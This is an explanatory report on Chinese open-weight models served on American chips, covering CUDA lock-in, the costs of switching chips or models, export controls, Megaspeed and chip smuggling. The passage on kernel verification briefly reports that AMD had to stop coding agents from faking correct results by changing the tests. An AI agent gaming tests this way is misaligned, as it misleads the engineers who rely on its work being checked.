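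### Changing chips, and how much CUDA matters

CUDA includes ready-made code and debugging tools that took Nvidia years to build. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s real moat was never the chips. AI has started rewriting it* describes CUDA as the company's main protection against competitors for two decades. Most buyers of Chinese models never write CUDA code, because they run the models on engines such as vLLM or SGLang. They still depend on CUDA indirectly. Engineers usually tune those engines for Nvidia's chips first, so the same model may run more slowly on another maker's chips.

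The best evidence that CUDA still keeps customers with Nvidia is an August 2026 study by Quilici and colleagues, who tested GLM-5.3 on coding-agent requests with SGLang. At 150 tokens per second per user, Nvidia's cost per token was as little as a fifth of AMD's. They concluded that Nvidia would have been cheaper even if AMD had given its chips away, because the operator would still pay for power and the data centre. With a fivefold difference in cost per token, free AMD chips would close the gap only if hardware made up at least 80% of AMD's hourly cost.

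This result covers one model, one engine and one speed, and SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* calls it "a snapshot, not a verdict". For the same model, the MI355X running AMD's own engine, ATOM, had better performance per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 rack on part of the range. By December 4, the MI355X and the B300 cost the same per token for GLM-5.3 at 125 tokens per second, while the GB300 rack cost a third as much per token.

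Google's chips have also become a real alternative for at least one Chinese model. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, published the first outside measurements of the Ironwood TPU, which customers can buy or rent from Google. The table compares them with results for AMD:

| Model and test | Rival chip | Result against Nvidia | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
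| Qwen3.5, agents, SGLang, 90 tokens per second | AMD MI355X | Nvidia over 20 times better | Quilici and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, agents | AMD MI355X | Level with a B200 on vLLM per dollar until August 21, then behind | Quilici and colleagues |
| Qwen3-Next 80B, vLLM | AMD MI355X | 1.27 times a B200's performance | Signal65 |
| Qwen3.5, fixed-length requests, 100 tokens per second | Google Ironwood | 19% cheaper than a B200, 34% cheaper than a B300 | Ibarra and colleagues |

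Google's result took hundreds of hours of engineering on a single model. It applies only to the eight-bit version on ordinary servers. Nvidia was still ahead on four-bit models and on setups where one group of chips processes prompts and another generates answers. In September, Google was still only planning to support Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 in the new software.

AMD's poor results with agents come from how the software handles long conversations. These overflow the chip's memory, so the engine moves part of the KV cache to the server's ordinary memory. Until version 7.14 of ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, vLLM had to make those transfers one at a time. In August, vLLM also could not split one long conversation between AMD chips, although it can between Nvidia chips.

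Tuning a chip for one kind of work doesn't always help with another. SemiAnalysis reported that Qwen3.5's throughput on the MI355X increased up to 19-fold in three months on fixed-length requests. Yet in August the chip was still far behind on agent workloads.

A buyer that stays with one chip maker still has to tune or rewrite kernels when it changes chips. SemiAnalysis notes that Kimi K3 needs specially tuned kernels on Nvidia's older H100. AMD's coming MI455X needs new kernels because its instruction set differs from the MI355X's. Some of the cost people attribute to leaving Nvidia is therefore the cost of changing chips, whether or not the buyer changes suppliers.

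Coding agents are reducing the work needed to move a model to another chip. *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026) reports that moving to AMD's MI355X chip took about three days with Claude, down from as much as 12 months, though this was for one model and only for reading prompts. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) describes how Anthropic's head of compute, Tom Brown, used Claude over a weekend to get the company's serving software running on AMD hardware. Most ministries don't have engineers like Anthropic's, but they can use the same kind of tools.

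Checking the new kernels is now harder than writing them. AMD's testing software at one point measured the old kernel instead of the one its agent had written, and AMD had to stop agents from faking correct results by changing the tests. Shan and colleagues also found an error that a speed test would miss. In one AMD setup, DeepSeek's R1 scored about 80% on school mathematics when it handled 64 requests at once, and about 94% at every other load. AMD had not fixed this by July.

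A buyer running a common model on a single server can probably switch from Nvidia at modest cost, perhaps after waiting some weeks for better software. Moving a service that spreads long agent conversations over many servers is much harder. Meta uses Nvidia's, AMD's and its own chips partly to avoid lock-in, but *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's long history of Nvidia-specific work as an obstacle to this.

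### Why open weights make it possible to change chips

The owner of a closed model decides which chips it runs on. AMD says Anthropic will deploy up to two gigawatts of its MI450 chips, starting in the first half of 2027. Claude's customers won't have to adapt the model to those chips, but they can't move it to a cheaper chip if Anthropic decides against it. A buyer with Kimi's weights can try any chip that has enough memory and a working inference engine.

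Laboratories design models with particular chips in mind, which limits the buyer's choice. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel explains that DeepSeek shaped its model's experts for Nvidia's Hopper generation, and that Google's TPUs run the model poorly as a result. A buyer that expects to change chips should prefer a model that already runs well on two makers' hardware.

### Leaving the model developer

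A buyer can keep using a DeepSeek model it has downloaded, but DeepSeek can stop publishing new versions. Alibaba kept its flagship Max models closed from late 2025 until July 2026, when it said it would publish the weights of the next one. A developer can also charge for later versions, as Moonshot does for large providers of Kimi K3. China's draft export controls could also delay releases.

A buyer cut off from new versions would fall behind quickly. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed models on December 3. If nothing replaced it for a year and closed models kept improving, it would be 458 days (about 15 months) behind.

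If one Chinese laboratory stopped publishing its models, the buyer could switch to a good open model from another. If Beijing stopped them all, the best replacement today would be Amazon's Ergo, which is 177 days behind the closed models. The buyer would then be 84 days further behind than with the Chinese models, and would also have to do the work of switching. This assumes that American open models would keep improving without Chinese ones to learn from, though at least one of them, Inkling, drew on Kimi in training.

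Most of the work of switching models is in adapting or replacing what the buyer has built around the old one. Fine-tuning changes one model's weights, and those changes won't fit a model with a different design. The buyer can reuse the training examples, so they are worth keeping. Prompts need rewriting because models respond differently to the same instructions, and agent tools need new templates and parsers. The small model used for speculative decoding also has to match the large one.

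There is little public evidence on how long it takes to replace a model. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote that replacing models derived from Chinese ones can take "months of work". Sharma, who is less worried about present dependence, describes a ministry that can retrain on an American model "next quarter". The committees and Sharma all seem to have a few months in mind. That is a real burden, but a small one compared with replacing a telephone network.

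The committees also warn that companies can adapt and rename a model before it reaches a customer, as with Cursor's Composer 2, so a buyer may have to find out where its models came from before it can replace them.

### The argument that China seeks lasting dependence

The House committees argue that cheap open models are part of a Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. In the foreword to their November report, the chairmen quote "researchers at a state academy" who described a combination of "low-cost technology exports" and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The chairmen name neither the academy nor the Chinese publication, so it is unclear whether the researchers were setting out government policy or giving their own view.

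The foreword also quotes an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Seeking influence is therefore official policy, but a country can have influence without making the users of its models dependent on it.

The committees' commercial evidence is stronger. They found that leading Chinese developers, supported by state investment funds and subsidized computing, were losing a lot of money while charging prices that American developers struggle to match. Together with licence terms like Kimi K3's, this fits a plan to win customers first and charge them later, though American technology companies often do the same without any state plan.

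Sharma compares the strategy to China's earlier export of telecom equipment. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in state credit for a national network. Ethiopia lost so much bargaining power that it later split the follow-on contract between ZTE and Huawei. Removing such equipment from rural networks in the United States has been expensive. Congress first provided $1.9 billion, but approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, and the work was still unfinished six years later.

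Sharma expects dependence to come from everything sold alongside the weights. Alibaba gives Qwen away partly to attract customers to its cloud, and Huawei has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa. In August 2025, DeepSeek released a model in a number format that it said was for the next generation of Chinese chips. Eight Chinese chip makers had DeepSeek's spring 2026 model running the day it came out.

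The main reply is that running weights on the buyer's own servers creates a weaker dependence than buying telecom equipment or using a foreign API. A telephone company needs spare parts and updates from the manufacturer, and has to send crews to every mast to replace the equipment. A foreign API provider can cut off a customer the same day. A ministry with its own servers can keep using its current model while it tests another on the same chips. Sharma accepts much of this and calls a ministry that can switch next quarter "a shopper", but warns that switching could become harder if the ministry's fine-tuned models, tools and engineers' training all come to centre on one Chinese model family.

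The reply is convincing for a buyer with American chips, because that buyer has taken only the model from the Chinese package. The committees' argument is much stronger for a government that also takes Huawei's chips, cloud and training, since it would have to replace all of them to switch suppliers.

### A ministry with 1,000 B300s changes its model, then its chips

Suppose a ministry runs Kimi K3.1 Pro on 1,000 rented B300s and considers two separate changes. It could replace Kimi with Ergo and keep the chips, or keep Kimi and move to AMD's MI355X. The example depends on these assumptions:

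- The ministry is one year into a three-year lease at $2.26 per chip-hour, and would pay $1.50 for an MI355X. Both are SemiAnalysis' estimates for very large cloud companies, so a real ministry would probably pay more.
- Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same size and speed as K3.
- The ministry has five applications, each with its own fine-tuned version, and 40 prompts and tool definitions in total.
- It kept its training data and has no CUDA kernels of its own. vLLM or another engine it is willing to use supports both models on the chips in question.
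- A day of staff time costs $800, and checking one answer takes three minutes.

| | Kimi to Ergo, on the same B300s | B300 to MI355X, with the same Kimi |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and tools | 80 staff days | No change |
| Fine-tuned versions | 50 days | Copy the files |
| Serving setup | 10 days | 60 days |
| Checking answers | 100 days | 20 days |
| Staff cost | $192,000 | $64,000 |
| Extra chip cost | None | $1.9 million if the lease can end early, $24 million if it can't |
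| Time | 8 weeks with six people | 6 months for delivery, then 8 weeks |
| Capability lost | About 12 weeks of progress | None, if the tests pass |

Checking answers takes the most time when the model changes. The estimate allows 3,000 answers per application, which can rule out a rate of serious errors above about one in 1,000. When only the chips change, 600 answers per application should be enough, because the ministry can compare them with the same model's answers on the old chips.

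Fine-tuning the new versions takes little computing. For each version, training Ergo on 100 million tokens takes about 3.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is about nine hours of work for one B300 at 1,000 trillion operations per second, though the ministry would have to spread the job over many chips to fit it in memory.

A European ministry might prefer a European model, such as one from France's Mistral. The work would be about the same, but the ministry would probably give up more capability. In July, Ferrari described the American model Inkling as the strongest open model from any Western laboratory.

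The cost of changing chips depends mostly on the lease. SemiAnalysis' figures from late September imply that an MI355X processes about 8% more Kimi K3 tokens than a B300, so about 920 MI355Xs could replace the ministry's 1,000 B300s, at $12.1 million a year instead of $19.8 million. If the ministry can end its lease after running both sets of chips for eight weeks, it recovers the cost of switching in about three months. Otherwise, it pays $24 million over the remaining two years for chips it doesn't need.

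Changing chips could also make it harder to change models later. On the same September figures, 920 MI355Xs would do only as much work on DeepSeek V4 Pro as about 370 B300s. The gap has probably narrowed because AMD's software improved in October, but a ministry that buys just enough AMD chips for Kimi may have too few to switch to DeepSeek.

If the ministry wants to change both the model and the chips, it should change one at a time. Otherwise, it won't know whether a wrong answer comes from the new model or from the new chips' software. It can make either change easier by negotiating an exit clause in the lease and keeping one application running on a second model.

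## Judging what the chip export controls still achieve

US chip controls still make it harder for Chinese laboratories to train new models. They do little to stop finished models from spreading, because foreign companies run those models on American chips. Whether the policy works therefore depends on the aim, and US officials have pursued four:

| Aim of US chip policy | How far the policy achieves it in December 2026 |
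|---|---|
| Limit what Chinese laboratories can train | Partly. They have far less computing power than American laboratories, but some have used restricted chips |
| Limit their capacity to serve users | Yes for their own services, though Huawei's chips are easing the shortage. Hardly at all for published models |
| Keep foreign buyers on American chips | Yes outside China, mainly because Huawei has few chips to sell. Less and less inside China |
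| Keep foreign buyers on American models | No. The same chips run Chinese models just as well |

The first two aims belong to the controls on China. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar said the November rule would help protect "America's lead in the AI race". The other two belong to the effort to sell American AI abroad. AI Frontiers quotes White House adviser Sriram Krishnan summarizing that policy as "Winning the AI race = market share", but a country can win market share in chips while losing it in models.

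### Why the shortage limits the developer more than the model

The developer of an open-weight model, unlike the owner of a closed one, doesn't have to secure enough chips to serve every user, because other companies can serve the model too.

Suppose meeting worldwide demand for a new Chinese model would take 50,000 chips, and its developer has 10,000 to spare. If the model is closed, four fifths of the demand goes unmet. If the developer publishes the weights, foreign providers can supply the other 40,000 chips. The developer's own service stays the same size, but five times as many people can use the model. The developer gives up most of the income from the extra users and loses control over how they use the model.

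The shortage is real. Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, released GLM-4.7 in December 2025, and demand soon overwhelmed its servers. According to a commentary from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, Zhipu had to cap new sign-ups for its coding product at 20% of the earlier daily number. If demand had stayed at its earlier level, Zhipu was turning away four in five new customers, and presumably more, since demand had risen. In February, Amazon began selling the same model on Bedrock, so developers Zhipu had turned away could get it from an American company with plenty of chips.

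DeepSeek's service also had frequent slowdowns and interruptions, which the Asia Society takes as a sign that its chips were overloaded. Software faults can also cause outages, but the Asia Society is probably right, because DeepSeek warned in April that V4 would have limited capacity until Huawei delivered more chips.

Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the chip shortage to limited capital as well as to the controls. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Start-ups such as Moonshot have much less money than Alibaba and would be short of chips even if Nvidia could sell to them freely.

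The shortage also seems to be easing for some laboratories. DeepSeek has reportedly placed a large order for Huawei's 950DT chips, and it already serves V4.1 Flash on them with short waits. Sales of Nvidia's H200 could ease the shortage further because, as the Asia Society points out, a company that wants to serve users worldwide cheaply needs many decent chips more than the newest ones. Licensed sales have been small so far. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the government allowed the sales in December 2025. Nvidia shipped that much computing power in little more than a day in late 2025.

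A chip shortage may even encourage laboratories to publish their weights, because a laboratory that cannot serve most of its potential customers loses little income by letting others serve them. Alibaba fits this explanation, since it has a large cloud business and kept its best models closed for months, but one company's choice is weak evidence.

### Why training is different

No foreign company has a reason to pay to train a model for Moonshot, and Moonshot has no weights to publish until training is finished. A laboratory has to find thousands of chips itself and keep them linked together for months. It also needs chips for experiments before the final run. A shortage therefore affects training directly, unless the laboratory can rent chips abroad or get smuggled ones.

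Several laboratories evidently did one or the other. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by Will DePue, looked for evidence in the published weights. Before training starts, software fills a model with random numbers. These numbers depend partly on how many cores the chip has, and faint traces of them survive training. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of settings for ones that reproduced the traces.

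Six recent models, including DeepSeek's V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which need a US licence for export to China. A search that large should produce a match of about 8 standard deviations by chance, but the strongest match for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations. The method also correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had named it.

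This is strong evidence about which chips DeepSeek and Moonshot started training the models on, and weaker evidence that they finished on the same chips, though that seems likely. It does not show whether anyone broke the law, because it does not show where the chips were, and renting Blackwell chips in Malaysia or Thailand was legal at the time. Stanciuc reports that a senior White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining some chips illegally and using others remotely through a party in Thailand. According to Grunewald, Chinese financing documents also suggest that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, but Moonshot disputes the documents.

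Other laboratories still use older chips. The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Z.ai and Tencent all matched Hopper, the generation before Blackwell. The Z.ai match is also evidence against the claim that the company has stopped training on American chips, at least for the version DePue read.

The final training runs were surprisingly small. DePue estimated that Kimi K3 needed 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months, with an uncertainty range of 1,000 to 8,000 chips. The estimate is based on the usual rule of thumb for training compute, with chips running at 35% of their rated speed. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek V3, and DeepSeek reported using 2,048.

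Controls could stop a run of that size only if almost no chips got through. They can more easily limit how many experiments a laboratory runs first and how large a model it can try to train. American laboratories train on tens of thousands of chips. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times as much computing capacity as China and that its leading laboratories are six to nine months ahead.

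Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that this approach is out of date, because laboratories can make up for missing chips with more efficient models. DeepSeek did so with some success, and a sevenfold advantage has given the United States a lead of only a few months. But American laboratories can copy published methods and use them on more chips, so efficiency alone does not let a laboratory with fewer chips catch up. Chinese laboratories also seem to have stayed close partly by distilling American models, which chip controls do not prevent.

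### Megaspeed, rented chips and smuggling

The best-known supplier of American chips to Chinese companies was Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore. It bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald cites reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Kimi K3's training run would have needed about 2% of that number of chips.

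Megaspeed could generally rent out the chips legally as long as it did not count as a Chinese company. It came close to counting as one, because Alibaba reportedly lent it money and took Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral.

US officials also suspect that some of the chips went to China. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it found about 86,000 chips and could not find the other 50,000. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

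*Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, describes servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia and may have gone on to another country, contrary to what the buyers had declared. In February 2026 the police found too little evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence over the declarations. They warned the former executive for knowingly giving them inaccurate information, and are still investigating the company and six other people. The ministry also complains that the server maker Supermicro gave it little help.

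The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department now leads a criminal case. The affair became a political scandal in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after admitting to a relationship with a Megaspeed executive, though he had returned by early December. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on November 23.

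US prosecutors under the Trump administration have charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations besides the Megaspeed case. Two studies try to estimate the whole smuggling trade. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares two countries' customs records, and *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) looks for chips that left the factories but never appeared in a known data centre. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* relays a forecast of rented capacity from the South China Morning Post.

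| Estimate by | What it covers | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald | Smuggled and rented chips together | Analyst's overall estimate | "Almost half" of China's AI computing power |
| Nanos and colleagues | Restricted Nvidia chips inside China | Shipments compared with known data centres, plus trade data | More than 1.5 gigawatts |
| Juniewicz | Chips smuggled through Malaysia, 2024–25 | China's recorded server imports ($3.8 billion) less Malaysia's recorded exports ($0.6 billion) | About $3 billion |
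| ServerNews | Chips that Chinese companies use abroad | Press forecast | Equal to 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027 |

The second and third results differ widely but do not conflict. At Megaspeed's average of $34,000 per chip, $3 billion would buy about 90,000 chips. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts including cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would power 750,000 to a million chips. The first figure is smaller because it covers only one route through one country.

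Trade records can also mislead. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it sent the server, so their figures would differ even without smuggling. The figures also include ordinary servers, though Nanos and colleagues answer that servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, and only AI servers cost that much.

Some of those AI servers may be legal. Grunewald's 40,000 licensed H200s would fill 5,000 servers, worth about $2 billion at $400,000 each. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in public statistics for 2026, so licensed sales could explain less than a fifth of it. Large-scale smuggling seems very likely, though the total is very uncertain.

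### What the November rule has changed so far

The November rule lets a data centre rent about 333 B200s to Chinese companies without a licence. DePue estimates that Kimi K3's final training run took roughly 6,000 chip-months, so 333 chips would need about a year and a half to repeat it. A laboratory such as Moonshot could still rent 300 chips from each of twenty unconnected operators and use them for inference and small experiments, but it could not easily use them as one machine.

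After two and a half weeks, the evidence is about shipments and finance. Nvidia has halted AI servers for Southeast Asia, and Nanos and colleagues mention that Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there that they cannot deliver servers already on order. Data centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* describes model developers under pressure from this rule and from American laboratories acting against copying.

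None of this yet shows that a Chinese laboratory has cancelled or shrunk a training run. Existing rentals above the threshold can continue until February 17, 2027. The controls also have gaps. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, and they believe re-exports from the United States are the largest source of smuggled chips.

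Goujon and Reynolds, in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), estimated what stricter or looser controls would do over several years. They compared the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms, including rented chips:

| Policy | US advantage in 2027 | 2030, if China's chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
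| Chinese firms may rent through large American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement against rental and smuggling, and no H200 sales | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement would make a big difference in 2027. But by 2030, strict controls with fast Chinese chip production would give the same fivefold advantage as loose controls with slow production. Huawei's factories could then matter as much as any US action on rentals. This is probably why the November rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made abroad, which Morrison Foerster describes as narrowing the exceptions open to foreign factories.

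Rhodium Group does not expect the United States to adopt either policy in full. It thinks fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of White House advisers will probably lead to a policy between the two.

### Keeping foreign buyers on American chips

American companies still design nearly all the AI chips used outside China, and US controls on Chinese chip production are part of the reason. The Asia Society cites estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, spends 40 to 50% more than TSMC on a comparable process, and that the share of its chips that work is only about a third of TSMC's. Huawei, whose AI chips SMIC makes, therefore has few to export.

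Controls on buyers have the opposite effect, because a company that waits months for a US licence has a reason to talk to Huawei. The November rule serves the first aim but somewhat undermines the third, though the harm will stay small while Huawei is short of chips.

American companies are losing the Chinese AI chip market. Chinese chips had more than half of it by July, and analysts expect them to reach 90%, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

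Nvidia sees this as the main failure of the controls. According to Rhodium Group, Huang and like-minded people in the industry argue that tighter controls speed up China's move to its own chips and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American ones. In their view, if Chinese laboratories build their models on Nvidia's chips, users of those models elsewhere will want those chips too, and the United States will keep its lead in hardware. Nvidia has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the argument rests on three premises that can be tested.

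A model built for American chips stays partly tied to them, as the poor performance of DeepSeek's Hopper-era models on Google's TPUs shows. But the tie is getting weaker, because engineers can write new kernels for another chip and coding agents are making that work cheaper.

Huang also assumes that laboratories with access to American chips will not prepare their models for Chinese ones. DeepSeek is a counterexample. According to DePue's evidence, it started V4 on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, yet V4 ran on Huawei's chips on the day of its release. The Asia Society notes that China has pursued its own chip industry since 2014, eight years before the main US controls. More access to Nvidia's chips might still slow the move to Chinese ones, since engineers prefer tools they know.

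The last premise is that dependence gives Washington power over China. It did in November, when Washington could threaten Chinese laboratories' access to rented chips because the laboratories relied on them. But each use of that power gives the laboratories another reason to stop relying on American chips. Rented chips also give Washington more leverage than chips sold to China, which keep working if Washington later changes its policy.

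Refusing to sell chips to China also costs less than usual at the moment. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, found that chip production now limits the growth of AI (CNAS 2026). While Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, any chip it doesn't sell to China goes to another customer. The cost would rise if supply caught up with demand.

### How success in chips can undermine American models

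In November 2026 Jacob Feldgoise, Hanna Dohmen and Sam Bresnick wrote that US policy contains a paradox. The government wants the world to use both American chips and American models, but as American chips spread through Latin America, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, inference providers rent them to serve Chinese models. The spread of American chips therefore helps Chinese models compete, which gives China influence and its laboratories some revenue. The three writers welcome the November rule, but it doesn't address this problem.

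AI Frontiers made a related case against chip exports in December 2025. Officials such as Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, had compared AI with 5G, where the United States failed to offer other countries an alternative to Huawei. AI Frontiers replied that a country that buys Huawei's 5G equipment must also use Huawei's software, while an AI chip can run anyone's model. Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's order on AI exports, acknowledged that the United States might subsidize data centres abroad and then find them running Chinese models.

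The point about technology is correct, because a buyer of Nvidia's chips has no technical reason to choose an American model and can learn from public benchmarks how to run Kimi well. Outside China, Chinese models also depend on American chips, since hardly any providers there can be using Huawei's.

It is less certain that exports are the cause. Together AI, Fireworks and Amazon can serve a Chinese model from data centres in the United States, where most of the world's computing power is. If the US government stopped all chip exports, a company in Jakarta could still use DeepSeek through a server in Virginia, with a slightly longer delay. Export limits would mainly affect buyers that need the chips in their own country, to comply with the law or to keep control.

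More chips abroad also help American models, including closed ones such as Claude. AI Frontiers expects Chinese models to gain more, because many companies and governments prefer models they can run themselves, and most of the best of these are Chinese. That last claim was fair in 2025, but it could stop being true without any change in chip policy if American open-weight models keep improving, as they did with Amazon's Ergo in December 2026.

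Not every user of a Chinese model would otherwise choose an American one. Some would pay for Claude or GPT, and others would download Ergo, but a company that uses Kimi only because it is cheap might otherwise use no AI for that job. The United States loses sales or influence only when users from the first two groups choose a Chinese model, and nobody has measured how large those groups are.

Supporters of exports have two replies. Fedasiuk (2026) argues in *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”* that the United States should sell computing power widely, but not to China. This policy would keep the income and influence that come from supplying chips, and accept that customers will choose their own models. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, warned that if American technology is hard to buy, countries will take Huawei's chips along with DeepSeek's models.

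In 2025, AI Frontiers answered that Huawei was not exporting AI chips and would not until it had met demand in China. That part is now out of date because Huawei Cloud has begun renting out Ascend clusters abroad, though probably too few to replace American chips in many countries. Even so, Sacks's warning is more realistic than it was a year ago, and Washington is better off if a Chinese model runs on an American chip than on a Chinese one.

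### Where a dollar spent on Kimi K3 goes

One way to test how much China gains when an American company serves a Chinese model is to compare a dollar a customer pays an American provider for Kimi K3 with a dollar paid to Moonshot and a dollar paid to a closed American laboratory.

The split assumes that computing accounts for half of the price. On a fully busy B300, computing would take about 39 cents of each dollar at DeepSeek's April price for V4 Pro, but only 6 cents at DeepInfra's price for V4.1 Flash. Idle chips raise both figures, so 50 cents is a guess on the high side of the range. The split also assumes that half of the computing cost goes to the chip maker. Megaspeed paid about $34,000 per chip, including the chip's share of the server, which is 43% of what a B300 costs over four years at SemiAnalysis' rate of $2.26 an hour. Newer chips are more expensive, so half is plausible.

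| Who receives the money | $1 to an American provider for Kimi K3 | $1 to Moonshot for Kimi K3 | $1 to a closed American laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | About 25 cents, usually to Nvidia or AMD | Unknown, because it depends on which chips Moonshot uses | About 25 cents, to Nvidia, Google or another designer |
| Data centre and electricity | About 25 cents | About 25 cents, but in unknown countries | About 25 cents |
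| Model developer | Nothing if the provider's annual sales are below $20 million. Above that, an unknown share | About 50 cents | About 50 cents |
| Provider | About 50 cents, less any payment to Moonshot | None | None |

These amounts are before staff, research and tax, and Nvidia passes some of its share on to TSMC in Taiwan. On these figures, most of a dollar spent with an American provider stays with American companies unless Moonshot's share is very large. If Moonshot negotiated 20%, the provider and its suppliers would still receive 80 cents. With DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, whose licence requires no payment, they would receive the whole dollar. The revenue part of the paradox argument is therefore weak for most Chinese models, and for Kimi it depends on unpublished contracts.

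Saving chips can matter more to Moonshot than its share of each dollar customers spend. Moonshot keeps more when a customer pays it directly, but it has to serve that customer with its own scarce chips. When an American provider serves the customer and pays Moonshot a royalty, Moonshot uses none of its chips. If Moonshot's servers are already full, it cannot serve the customer itself anyway, so even a royalty of 10 cents on the dollar is extra income that it could spend on training.

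The comparison with the closed laboratory also needs care, because at July prices a dollar bought five to thirty times as many tokens from the leading Chinese models. Suppose a customer moves a job that cost $5 on a closed model to Kimi on an American provider, where it costs $1. The closed laboratory loses $5 in sales, the provider and Moonshot together gain $1, and the customer saves $4. If the customer is Airbnb or DoorDash, the saving stays in the United States too. American laboratories lose sales and have less to spend on their next models, but the American economy as a whole may not be worse off.

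China's clearer gain is influence. More engineers learn to work with its models, more products depend on them, and more answers may repeat the Chinese government's views on sensitive subjects. This gain is hard to value in money, and it does not depend on whether Moonshot is paid.

### The delay before controls affect the next models

Chip controls cannot recall Kimi K3, K3.1 Pro or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Thousands of companies have copies or can get them, and American chips will run them for years. The controls can affect only later models, and the effect takes time to appear.

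If a laboratory loses rented chips in February 2027, the first models that the rule could visibly weaken would come out in about summer 2027, because a training run starting in February would have taken two or three months, followed by further training and testing. Laboratories may also hide the effect for a while by improving an older model. Kimi K3.1 Pro may be K3 with more training, since DePue found that it started from the same random numbers.

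Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, raises the possibility of a lag of up to nine months, compared with about three months for the best Chinese model now. If that happened and American open models such as Ergo stayed about six months behind, the strongest model a ministry could download would be American. Chip controls would then serve the fourth aim after all, by holding back the quality of Chinese models rather than by determining where the chips are.

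The American lead might not last. Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. A buyer such as Airbnb, with routine work, might also stay with a cheap Chinese model that is nine months old.

Several measurements would show whether the delay is happening:

| Measurement | If the controls are working | If they are not |
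|---|---|---|
| Lag of new Chinese models behind closed ones, taken on each release day | Above six months by late 2027 | Still about two to four months |
| Chip traces in models that laboratories begin training after February 2027 | Hopper or Chinese chips | Blackwell or newer |
| Estimated size of final training runs | Level or falling, while American runs grow | Growing as fast as American runs |
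| Number and price of servers reaching China through Southeast Asia | A sharp fall | No change, or the same trade through new countries |
| Sign-up limits and outages at Chinese laboratories | More of them | Fewer |

Each kind of evidence has weaknesses. Now that laboratories know about the traces, they can erase them, for example by changing how they generate the initial random numbers. Sign-up limits can result from high demand for a successful model as well as from a lack of chips.

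A longer lag could also result from American laboratories' action against distillation, which began at about the same time. Comparing Chinese laboratories would help to separate this effect from that of the chip controls. The September advisory accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai of copying American models, but DePue found traces of Blackwell only in the first two. If DeepSeek and Moonshot lost ground to Z.ai during 2027, losing access to chips would be the likelier explanation. If all three fell behind together, it would be hard to say how much of the delay the chip controls had caused.

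## Choosing a government policy toward Chinese models on American chips

Chip controls may slow the development of future Chinese models, but they don't affect those already published. A government that objects to the published models has to act on the models or on the companies that use them. The US government has done little of this so far. As of December 2026, a private American company may still run any Chinese open-weight model, and most of the options below are proposals.

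| Option | Legal tool | Position in December 2026 | Effect on a country that owns American chips |
|---|---|---|---|
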